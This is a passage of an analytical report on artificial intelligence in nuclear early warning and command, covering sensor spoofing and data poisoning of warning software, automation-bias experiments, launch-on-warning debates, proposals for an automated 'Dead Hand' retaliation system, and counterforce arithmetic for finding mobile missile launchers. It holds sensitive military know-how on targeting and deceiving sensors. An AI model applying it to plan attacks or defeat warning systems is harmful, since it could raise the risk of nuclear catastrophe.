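An enemy might also cause errors on purpose. Hruby and Miller describe two methods. In data poisoning, the enemy corrupts the examples a program learns from. In spoofing, the enemy gives a trained program an input designed to mislead it, such as an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Either method could hide a real launch or cause the program to report a false one. A third country could fake an attack to draw two others into a conflict.

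An enemy would find it physically difficult to fool an infrared satellite and a distant radar at the same moment with matching signals. Corrupting the program that combines their data might be easier, because the enemy would have to break into only one system. This would still take great skill, since military networks are well guarded, but relying on one program to combine the data makes that program a more valuable target.

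An enemy could also discredit a warning system by triggering false alarms until officers stop believing it, a danger Nuño and Standley raise. If an enemy could cause one false alarm a month, the credibility of the crisis alarm would fall from 99 percent to about 3 percent. The false alarms would also be dangerous if officers believed them.

### Do people trust machines too much?

States rely on people to catch these errors, but people may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. In 2003, faulty identification by American Patriot air defense systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews had fallen into the habit of leaving the systems on automatic settings. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes rejected the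 ship's computer identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot the plane down.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and the person could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing.

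People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Some of these changes followed good advice, so the rates do not measure how often AI led people to a wrong answer.

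*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 18 percent for the survey group and 8 percent for the cadets. The survey group had also scored lower during practice, at 52 percent, barely better than guessing, against the cadets' 77 percent. But the difference in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

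Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include rounds in which the person was already right and had nothing to change. They count 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if none were excluded (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds). So the experiment is better evidence about trusting wrong advice than about distrusting good advice.

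Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot prove it because the two groups took the survey three years apart and the cadets were volunteers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

Other research suggests that soldiers may distrust AI more than they overtrust it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose summary Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a realistic copy of an AI targeting system. The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might kill many bystanders. Explaining the AI's advice reduced this aversion. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The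 bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work.

None of these experiments reproduced a missile warning center. The officers at such a center are experts with an enormous stake in being right, which should make them careful. But they have only minutes to decide, and a fused score gives them no picture to check. Reliability is also a danger, because people tend to make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently accurate. At a rate of one false alarm every 274 years, an officer with a 30-year career would have only about an 11 percent chance of serving during one.

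Trust in a warning depends as much on procedures as on attitudes. Russia's system sends its warning to the leadership automatically, according to Hruby and Miller, while the duty officer can argue through a separate channel that it is an error. The officer then has to stop a warning that is already on its way. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led US Northern Command, urged Congress to let people supervise missile detection instead of approving each step, because machines are faster.

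An incident in early 2026 showed how an AI error can get past people who might have caught it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an American intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The report was not a missile warning, and officials had far longer than ten minutes to check it, but they caught the mistake as the officers did in 1979, by going back to the source.

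### The case for AI as a check

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that it could prevent more errors than it causes. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that better recognition would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), which lists greater confidence in warnings among the main opportunities. It also reports a concern that keeping a person in control may not be enough if AI makes that person's information less reliable.

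The argument for trusting AI is strongest for routine faults, because a program that watches sensors for strange readings, one of the uses Agahi recommends, can learn from years of real malfunctions. People also make mistakes when they are tired or frightened. Horowitz warns that officers who distrust good software might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. He also doubts that militaries would rush to automate early warning fully, since they want their weapons to work and to remain under their control.

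The other possible benefit is time. Horowitz argues that faster recognition would let leaders think more slowly and carefully. Two extra minutes help most if leaders get new evidence in that time, such as the first radar contact or information from a call to the sensor site. They help less if leaders have to spend them reading more material from AI. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

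The safest arrangement would show officers the satellite and radar reports separately and use AI to look for reasons to doubt them. A mistake by such a program could still lead officers to dismiss a real attack, but it could not by itself confirm a false alarm. Using AI to confirm attacks more quickly is riskier, because a system that replaces the second sensor with a single score would save time by removing the check that makes an alarm believable.

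## How does better warning change a state's ability to retaliate?

Better warning improves a state's ability to retaliate most when an enemy can find and destroy its weapons. It hardly helps if the weapons can be kept hidden. A leader who learns of an attack in time can fire vulnerable missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. The leader can also move bombers, launchers and commanders out of danger without firing anything.

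### A worked exchange

Suppose a country has 400 missiles in silos and an attacker aims two warheads at each. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, regardless of whether the other one does. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so a country that launches none of its missiles before the warheads arrive can expect to keep 16.

Let q be the probability that the missiles leave their silos before the warheads arrive. The expected number available for retaliation is then

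400q + 16(1 − q) = 16 + 384q

The country would end up with 208 missiles on average if q is 0.5, and 323 if q is 0.8. In any single attack, it would end up with either all 400 missiles or about 16. A cautious attacker would worry most about the chance of facing 400.

After a warning, the leader must still decide to launch, and the order must reach the crews in time. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that American planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves at most 25 minutes of a half-hour flight for everything before it. Suppose the warning comes in time with probability 0.9, and the decision, order and launch then succeed with probability 0.6. Then q is 0.54 and the expected number of missiles is 223. Raising the first probability to 0.99 would increase that number to 244, while raising the second to 0.8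 would increase it to 292. In this example, a program that catches more attacks adds fewer missiles than one that gives the president and the crews enough time to finish.

Better warning adds almost nothing for submarines at sea. Suppose American submarines on patrol carry 700 warheads and 99 percent of those would survive an attack. If the United States rode out the attack, it would have 693 left, so even perfect warning could add only seven. A q of 0.5 would raise the expected American total across silos and submarines from 709 warheads to about 905, or by a little over a quarter.

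China would gain far more in proportion. *Is the Hunt Back On*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, models an American first strike on China's silos in 2035. Even if China had filled its new silo fields with armed missiles, no more than two or three would survive. If it had 320 armed missiles in silos and an even chance of launching them before the strike landed, about 160 would escape on average. The model depends on assumptions about accuracy and silo strength, and it covers only silos, but it helps explain China's interest in launching on warning.

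### Saving forces without firing them

A leader can send bombers into the air, order mobile launchers out of their garrisons and move to a bunker or an aircraft, and can reverse all of these steps if the alarm proves false. A launcher that drives for half an hour at 40 kilometers per hour could be up to 20 kilometers from the garrison the enemy has targeted. A bomber could be more than 100 kilometers from its base after about ten minutes in flight.

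Because these steps are reversible, they require much less certainty than a launch. If failing to act before a real attack would be B times as bad as acting on a false alarm, acting is the better choice when the probability of a real attack is above 1/(1 + B). For sending up bombers, B might be 1,000, since a false alarm would waste fuel and perhaps frighten the other side. The leader should then send them up at any probability above about 0.1 percent. For launching missiles, acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, while waiting during a real attack would mean losing some of the missiles. If starting the war is ten times as bad as losing those missiles, B is 0.1 and the leader should be about 91 percent sure before launching. An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real, the figure for an ordinary day in the false-alarm calculation, would justify sending up the bombers but not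 launching the missiles.

Half an hour of tactical warning is often too little time to move armed bombers and submarines in port out of danger. Adam Lowther and Derek Williams point out in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (War on the Rocks) that bomber crews would first have to bring weapons out of storage and load them. A short warning might therefore save only unarmed aircraft. Submarines in port also need longer to get away.

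Strategic warning could protect many more weapons. Suppose two days' notice lets the US Navy send three more missile submarines to sea. At about 81 warheads each, they would carry about 243 warheads out of danger. The silo force in the worked example would need a 63 percent chance of launching in time to save as many on average. AI that analyzes satellite images faster might therefore protect more warheads by giving the Navy time to get submarines out of port than by confirming a launch 20 seconds sooner.

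Dispersal alarms the other side, and a country cannot keep it up indefinitely because crews tire and aircraft need maintenance. If a warning program repeatedly led a country to disperse its forces over false alarms, those forces would be less able to stay dispersed later.

### Time to think or a reason to hurry?

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster detection gives leaders time to think. This applies best to a state that already plans to fire on warning, because each minute saved in detection gives its leaders another minute to decide.

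Good warning can also make leaders more careful by showing them what they face. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, describes how American intelligence in 1962 photographed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American commanders therefore planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the CIA had strong evidence of warheads there. Software that matched the two sightings might have changed those plans.

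A state cannot plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack until it trusts that warning. Better sensors could create that option, and Falcone and colleagues argue that even having the option puts pressure on a president to believe the sensors. A president who waited during a real attack would lose missiles that could have been fired. Greater accuracy might not offset this pressure. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth of their previous number but made leaders 20 times as likely to fire on one, the risk of a mistaken launch would double.

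The effect of better warning probably depends on what the state already planned to do. The United States has had the option to launch on warning for decades, so better warning would mainly give its president more time to decide. China has long planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so better warning could lead it to launch before the incoming missiles land. Horowitz adds that AI could speed up conventional war. Leaders who feared a sudden defeat might adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, even if their warning sensors had not changed.

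Falcone and colleagues recommend "decide under attack," which would let a president respond to a warning without making an irreversible choice. The idea comes from retired Admiral James Winnefeld, a former head of NORAD. The president could order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the attack killed the president or cut communications, the order would stand.

A delayed launch order that can be cancelled would remove some of the pressure to fire at once, but the attack could destroy silo missiles during the delay, so it suits a country with enough other weapons. It also makes safety depend on the cancellation getting through, whereas under an ordinary ride-out policy nothing is fired unless somebody sends an order. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications, but they expect the delay and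 the backup links to make a mistaken launch less likely, since a false attack would leave much of the network intact.

### Does the United States need to launch on warning?

According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the Minuteman missiles and their command posts. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue in *Launch Under Attack* (2023), also in War on the Rocks, that the country no longer needs the policy.

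One study simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silo-based missiles. The first three used one, two and three warheads per silo, respectively, and the fourth used every ballistic missile Russia had deployed. The study ran each attack 10,000 times and assumed in Russia's favor that every weapon worked and that no explosion disrupted another incoming warhead. On average, 205 missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 survived the largest.

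These results are much better for the United States than those in the worked example. In the smallest attack, a single warhead destroys its silo about 49 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the example. Additional warheads are also less effective than the first. If each had an independent 49 percent chance of destroying its silo, the largest attack, with three or four warheads per silo, would leave about 42 missiles instead of 102. One plausible reason is that Russia would use its most accurate missiles first, so the additional warheads would be less likely to destroy a silo.

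Montoya and Kemp then compare the surviving missiles with the targets that would remain. They count 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. With one aim point per silo, two per base and two warheads per aim point, the United States would need 300 of its 400 missiles to cover those targets, leaving 100 for others such as leadership and industry. After an all-out Russian attack, the Russian missiles are gone, and the United States has 102 silo missiles left for those other targets. By this measure, it has slightly more warheads per remaining target than before the attack. Launching all 400 on warning would have sent many of them toward empty silos.

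The calculation leaves out Russia's three bomber bases. The simulated attack does not use the bombers, so their bases would still be worth attacking, and that would take 12 of the 102 missiles. The assumption that Russia fires all its missiles matters more. If Russia instead emptied half its silos to put one warhead on each American silo, attacking Russia's other 63 silos and all its bases would take 174 of the 205 surviving American missiles, leaving 31 for other targets instead of 100.

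The calculation also assumes a single enemy. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, another CSIS article, says the United States would need to target about 460 Chinese intercontinental missiles as well as 560 Russian ones. A Russian attack would leave the Chinese missiles untouched, and aiming two warheads at each would take 920 warheads, more than twice the number of American silo missiles. These extra targets matter if deterrence requires the United States to threaten every enemy missile, as the article assumes in arguing for more warheads on American missiles, but much less if several hundred warheads on submarines are enough to deter both countries.

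Lowther and Williams reply that launch on warning deters an attack because Russia cannot know whether its warheads would hit loaded silos or empty ones. If the United States took its missiles off alert, Russia could attack in waves, using satellites to find the surviving silos before firing again. In their example, 400 warheads would leave 80 missiles, and another 80 warheads would leave 16. Russia would then need 480 warheads instead of 800 to get the same result.

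This works only if the 80 missiles stay in their silos between the waves. Lowther and Williams assume that giving up launch on warning would mean taking the missiles off alert, but Montoya and Kemp propose only that the president wait until sensors detect a nuclear explosion. If the command network still worked, the president could then fire the surviving missiles while Russia was still looking for them.

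Lowther and Williams make a stronger case that bombers and submarines in port are exposed. Russia could attack them with conventional cruise missiles, which are hard to detect. But firing silo missiles early would not save those forces. Lowther and Williams also expect a Russian attack to begin by disabling warning satellites and command networks, which would make launching on warning harder.

The two sides also disagree about the danger of accidents. Lowther and Williams compare the safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which every slice has holes but no hole runs through the whole stack. They note that other safeguards caught every past error. Falcone and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that launch under attack could line up the holes, because it encourages everyone to trust the early warning system.

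Satellites and radars can show that a missile is coming but not whether its warhead is armed, a problem that Montoya and Kemp say better detection cannot solve. In January 1984, a computer fault made an American Minuteman appear to be preparing to launch itself, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. If a similar fault launched a Russian missile, American sensors could not establish that it was an accident.

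Three former heads of US Strategic Command have called for dropping launch under attack. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review kept the option, but said the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response." The evidence supports that statement as long as the submarines at sea are safe. Montoya and Kemp say the United States could restore launch under attack if technology made its submarines and silos vulnerable. Lowther and Williams agree that a force able to survive a first strike would be better than a rushed decision, but think the United States still has to build such a force, with mobile missiles and dispersed bombers on alert.

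### The Soviet Dead Hand

Leaders may also fear that an attack will kill everyone who can order retaliation. The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, the backup launch network often called Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as semi-autonomous. Once Soviet leaders had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Rockets carrying radio transmitters could then send the launch order to the missile forces.

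Accounts differ on how much the officer had to decide. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, write that people remained fully involved. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article reposted by Reader Supported News, says the remaining missiles would launch once the sensors detected an attack. Some of the confusion may come from an earlier plan. *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites the journalist David Hoffman's finding that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s considered letting a computer alone order retaliation.

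Horowitz notes that experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. The evidence that it still works comes largely from Russian officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty," and a former commander, Viktor Yesin, later said that Russia had improved it. Both may be right, but Russia benefits if other countries believe them.

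Perimeter's trigger required nuclear explosions, so a false satellite alarm alone could not set it off. The system could reduce the need to launch on warning, because Soviet leaders could wait for proof of an attack without fearing that their deaths would prevent retaliation. The United States built similar communications rockets, but a person had to activate them. Reiner and Wehsener write that the United States never added an automatic trigger, for fear of accidents.

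### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019, Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to the US military, argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand* that the president might soon have too little time to respond to an attack. They feared that new hypersonic and cruise missiles could cut that time to six minutes or less.

They set out four possible responses. The United States could build forces better able to survive an attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place missiles near its opponents' borders to put those opponents under the same time pressure and push them toward arms control. Or it could build an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and order the launch.

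Critics of the article concentrated on the AI system. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that they had turned the article into a straw man. He still expected time pressure to change the order of events from "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct," with the president choosing a response before any attack.

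*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how such a system would work. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would show the president the chosen response that best matched it. In automatic mode, the system would order that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

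Manual mode is much less radical than the title suggests. A president who has thought through the choices in peacetime may decide better under pressure, and could do most of that preparation without AI. In automatic mode, the system would respond to incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter responded only after explosions. A false alarm that fooled all the algorithms could start a war without anyone being able to question it. Using algorithms of different designs would reduce this risk only if they did not share errors from relying on the same sensors or simulated attacks.

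O'Brien disputes the claim that new weapons have made the problem much worse. Hypersonic gliders are slower than ballistic missiles over long distances. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could threaten coastal cities but not Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien is right that gliders take longer to arrive, but radars detect them later, so the time left after radar confirmation could still shrink.

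O'Brien also doubts that AI could understand a nuclear crisis. A program that plays the board game Go, which Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned as an AI success, always knows where every piece is. In a war, though, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and attack the satellites and networks that carry other information. O'Brien would rather protect the president's ability to decide, with mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government has been destroyed.

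Reiner and Wehsener thought the argument over a Dead Hand was distracting from more likely uses of AI. They identified 99 of the 200 or more systems in American NC3 and judged that about 39 percent of them could plausibly use deep learning, AI built on many-layered neural networks. Most of the examples they name handle radio signals and communications. None of the designers they interviewed said they planned to use deep learning.

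Errors could add up across many systems. If 93 systems each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing during an attack, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 9 percent. Backups could keep most such failures from mattering. A country that rejected automatic launch could still face this risk, because it could rely on AI at many points between the sensor and the missile.

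### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to make retaliation certain, while Schwartz and Horowitz study whether a state could use automation for aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited conflict is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer might make the threat more believable and give the opponent more reason to back down. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, which gives the other driver more reason to.

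Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other AI will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order. They chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has not pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

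In September 2023, 800 British adults each read one of the two versions. In February 2024, about 1,060 did the same, but their versions left out the sentences stressing that Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat. The figures for MPs come from both the published article and an earlier draft, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025).

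| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear change | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

In the 2023 experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent when the threat was under Putin's control. But 42 to 47 percent supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. Automation did not significantly increase how threatening people found Russia or their support for military spending.

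The results for MPs are harder to explain because MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, with a computer in control, MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or found backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The difference of nine percentage points also represents only about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, and reading both versions may have drawn their attention to how the threats differed.

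The MPs' answers are better evidence that an explicit nuclear threat matters than that automation does. In a version where Putin warned NATO without mentioning nuclear weapons, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent, about four points lower than when he made an explicit threat and kept control himself. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a shorter account for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The MPs' answers support only the claim about backing down, and credibility is the only one of the two effects that the 2024 public sample clearly supports.

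The experimenters assigned the versions at random, so the differences in the public samples probably come from automation and not from who read which version. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 experiments on both politicians and the public, in which effects went in the same direction for both groups in over 98 percent of cases. This is some reason to apply public results to politicians, but their own experiment found a clear effect on credibility in the public and none among MPs, so the review is a weak guide to this question.

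The surveys cannot show how a prime minister would act. A real leader would have advisers, allies and secret intelligence, and would have to live with the result. The leader would also have to judge whether Russia had switched the system on, whereas participants in the experiment were told to take this as confirmed. Putin could be bluffing, or could have kept a way to override the computer.

The experiments also tested an automatic nuclear response to conventional attacks, not to a nuclear strike. Automation may add less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear strike, because an enemy already has good reason to expect that retaliation. The surveys measured how people respond to an automated threat, not whether a leader would be willing to make one. Horowitz expects countries to be most tempted to automate if they doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, such as North Korea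 or perhaps Pakistan.

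## Can AI find mobile missile launchers?

Russia and China can safely wait out a doubtful alarm only if they expect enough of their weapons to survive an attack, and both rely partly on launchers that move and hide. To destroy one, an attacker must detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, and hit it before it drives out of range. AI can help most by identifying vehicles and reducing the time analysts spend on images. It can do little about the hours when no sensor covers the launcher's location, or the minutes a missile takes to reach its target.

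### Minutes and square kilometers

A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t can end up anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². At 40 kilometers per hour in open country, the circle covers 35 square kilometers after five minutes and 1,257 after thirty.

Launchers for the largest missiles are too heavy for most open country, so the attacker usually needs to search only the roads. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) uses an average of 0.17 kilometers of standard road per square kilometer of Chinese territory. At that density, the five-minute circle contains about 6 kilometers of road and the thirty-minute circle about 214.

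AI shortens the time it takes to find a launcher in an image. Suppose an image takes ten minutes to reach the ground, an analyst needs an hour to find the launcher in it, and a missile from a submarine takes 14 minutes to arrive. The launcher has 84 minutes to move, and the circle it could be in grows to about 9,850 square kilometers. Software that did the analyst's work in one minute would cut that area to about 870 square kilometers. If the image and the analysis took no time at all, the circle would still grow to 274 square kilometers during the missile's flight.

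A nuclear attacker could compensate for some of that uncertainty by using extra warheads. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy any launcher within about 2.9 kilometers, and that the launcher would keep driving during the missile's 14-minute flight. On roads of average density, the attacker would need two warheads for a launcher moving at 20 kilometers per hour and eight for one moving at 40. Very dense roads would double those numbers. Li concluded that the United States could destroy 20 Chinese launchers if it knew where all of them were at the start.

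China now has 132 intercontinental mobile launchers. Covering them at eight to 16 warheads each would take 1,056 to 2,112 warheads, more than the 970 deployed on American submarines. If the launchers were moving at 20 kilometers per hour, it would take 264 to 528, and fewer still if they were parked together in their garrisons. An attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on whether the crews have already dispersed.

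### Satellites, drones and radio signals

Commercial satellites already photograph most places every day. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes two constellations run by the American company Planet. Its 21 SkySats can photograph a given place six times a day on average, at a resolution of half a meter. More than 150 smaller Doves photograph the whole Earth daily at 4 meters. A launcher 18 meters long and 2.5 meters wide would fill about 36 by 5 pixels in a SkySat picture. In a Dove picture it would be less than five pixels long and under one pixel wide, too small to distinguish from a truck.

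Six satellite visits a day leave an average gap of four hours. Planet planned to increase this to as many as 30 visits, or one every 48 minutes, but a launcher could still drive 32 kilometers between pictures. Falling costs make larger constellations possible. Each French SPOT satellite of the late 1980s cost $200 million to build, while a SkySat costs less than $5 million and produces much sharper pictures. More satellites would shorten the gaps, but ordinary cameras still would not be able to see through clouds or in the dark.

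Radar satellites work at night and through clouds. In imaging mode, the satellite collects echoes along its path and a computer combines them into one sharp picture, which works well for parked vehicles. In moving-target mode, the radar detects vehicles moving toward or away from it by the slight change in the frequency of their echoes. This mode misses anything stationary, including a launcher that has just stopped. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that analysts have overestimated these sensors because they neglected such limits. AI could help recognize launchers in radar pictures and estimate which road a vehicle took after the radar lost it.

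Drones can fill the gaps between satellite passes by staying over one area for hours. They produce more video than people can watch, but AI can search it for vehicles. AI can also let one operator control many drones with different sensors, so one drone can check what another has found. Drones can only do this if they survive over enemy territory.

Radio signals offer another way to find launchers. Crews may radio their headquarters and the fuel, security and command vehicles that travel with them. If several receivers pick up the same transmission, analysts can calculate where it came from, but an estimate from satellites alone may be off by several kilometers. During the Iraq war, the United States built the Real Time Regional Gateway, which combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate transmitters more precisely. AI could learn which patterns of signals usually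 accompany a launcher.

### A hundred launchers among a million trucks

Suppose a country has a million trucks and 100 launchers. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, recognizes 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes 0.1 percent of the trucks for launchers. It would flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 trucks, so only about 9 percent of the flagged vehicles would be launchers. The same problem occurs in missile warning because attacks are rare.

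If 100 analysts divided up the flagged pictures and spent one minute checking each, they would need about 11 minutes. A launcher could drive 7 kilometers in that time.

A second type of sensor might help more. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. If the attacker lists only vehicles that both sensors flag, the list includes about one truck but only about 90 launchers. If the attacker accepts a detection from either sensor, the list includes nearly every launcher but also about 2,000 trucks. An attacker trying to prevent all retaliation would probably prefer the longer list, and would then need weapons for all those trucks or time to rule them out.

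Loss doubts that image recognition can be good enough to find mobile launchers. Designers have many pictures of trucks and few of launchers. If one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher, a program that never flags anything will classify 99.99 percent of vehicles correctly, so training for overall accuracy can produce a program that misses launchers. Adding artificial pictures of launchers may cause more false alarms, because some trucks will resemble them. Loss also points out that a launcher differs from a truck mainly in its function, which a picture may not show.

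Image recognition has improved greatly since Loss wrote in 2019, and designers can penalize a missed launcher more heavily than a false alarm. But designers cannot control what an enemy's launchers will look like in a war.

Intelligence from other sources can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, Kallenborn (2019) points out in reply to Loss that militaries would use AI alongside spies, aircraft and knowledge of how the enemy operates. If such information narrowed the search to an area with 10,000 trucks and all 100 launchers, the same classifier would still flag 95 launchers but only about ten trucks. The attacker would then rely mostly on the information that narrowed the search, and any launcher outside the area would escape.

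### Following a launcher from space

If a launcher can move again before the attack, the attacker has to keep tracking it after finding it. Li examined whether 21 American radar satellites, then being planned, could follow a Chinese launcher from one hiding place to the next. Each would orbit at 1,000 kilometers and cover a given place for about 13 minutes before another took over.

Roadside obstacles would block much of a satellite's view. Li estimated that a satellite would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher on a street beside three-story buildings or a road between steep hills, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees. A launcher driving across the radar's line of sight would also disappear for 36 to 100 seconds, because it would be moving neither toward the satellite nor away from it. If that happened at a busy intersection, the radar might pick up the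 wrong vehicle afterward.

AI could reduce such mix-ups by comparing speeds, routes and the strength of the echoes. But following a moving launcher for a whole day would take about 112 handovers between satellites. If each had a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of all of them succeeding would be about one in three.

China could also make its launchers harder to detect by covering them with flat panels that deflect radar waves. Li calculated that cutting the radar echo to a fifth of its strength would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and cutting it to a fiftieth would raise the number to 200. Li concluded that simple countermeasures would defeat continuous tracking.

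*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion using a later, more detailed model that simulated both the satellites' search and the attacks that would follow. In the model, tracking required at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, while several effective countermeasures were cheap or already available. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a 2023 talk at Stanford University, MacDonald argued that other scholars underestimate the difficulty of tracking because they assume crews will operate their launchers poorly.

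Cheaper satellites may have made MacDonald's cost estimate too high, although radar needs far more power than a SkySat camera because it sends out its own signal. The countermeasures are a better reason for doubt, since they would work against cheap satellites too. But both models cover only radar in space, and an attacker could also use drones and radio intercepts, which might find a launcher again after the satellites lost it.

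### North Korea's roads

In a 2017 model of North Korea, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press added drones to the search. As Loss reports, they found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones outside North Korean airspace and four inside it could constantly watch about 97 percent of the roads.

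The drones matter more than their number suggests because their constant coverage would close the gaps between satellite passes. Fifty passes a day leave an average gap of 29 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive 19 kilometers. Even under constant coverage, a careful crew would try to park in a tunnel or on the 3 percent of roads that remain uncovered. The model also counts any launcher within a sensor's view as found, so it leaves out the problem of telling launchers from trucks.

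North Korea makes that problem harder by using similar vehicles for nuclear and conventional weapons. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Even a perfect picture of a launcher might not show which kind it has.

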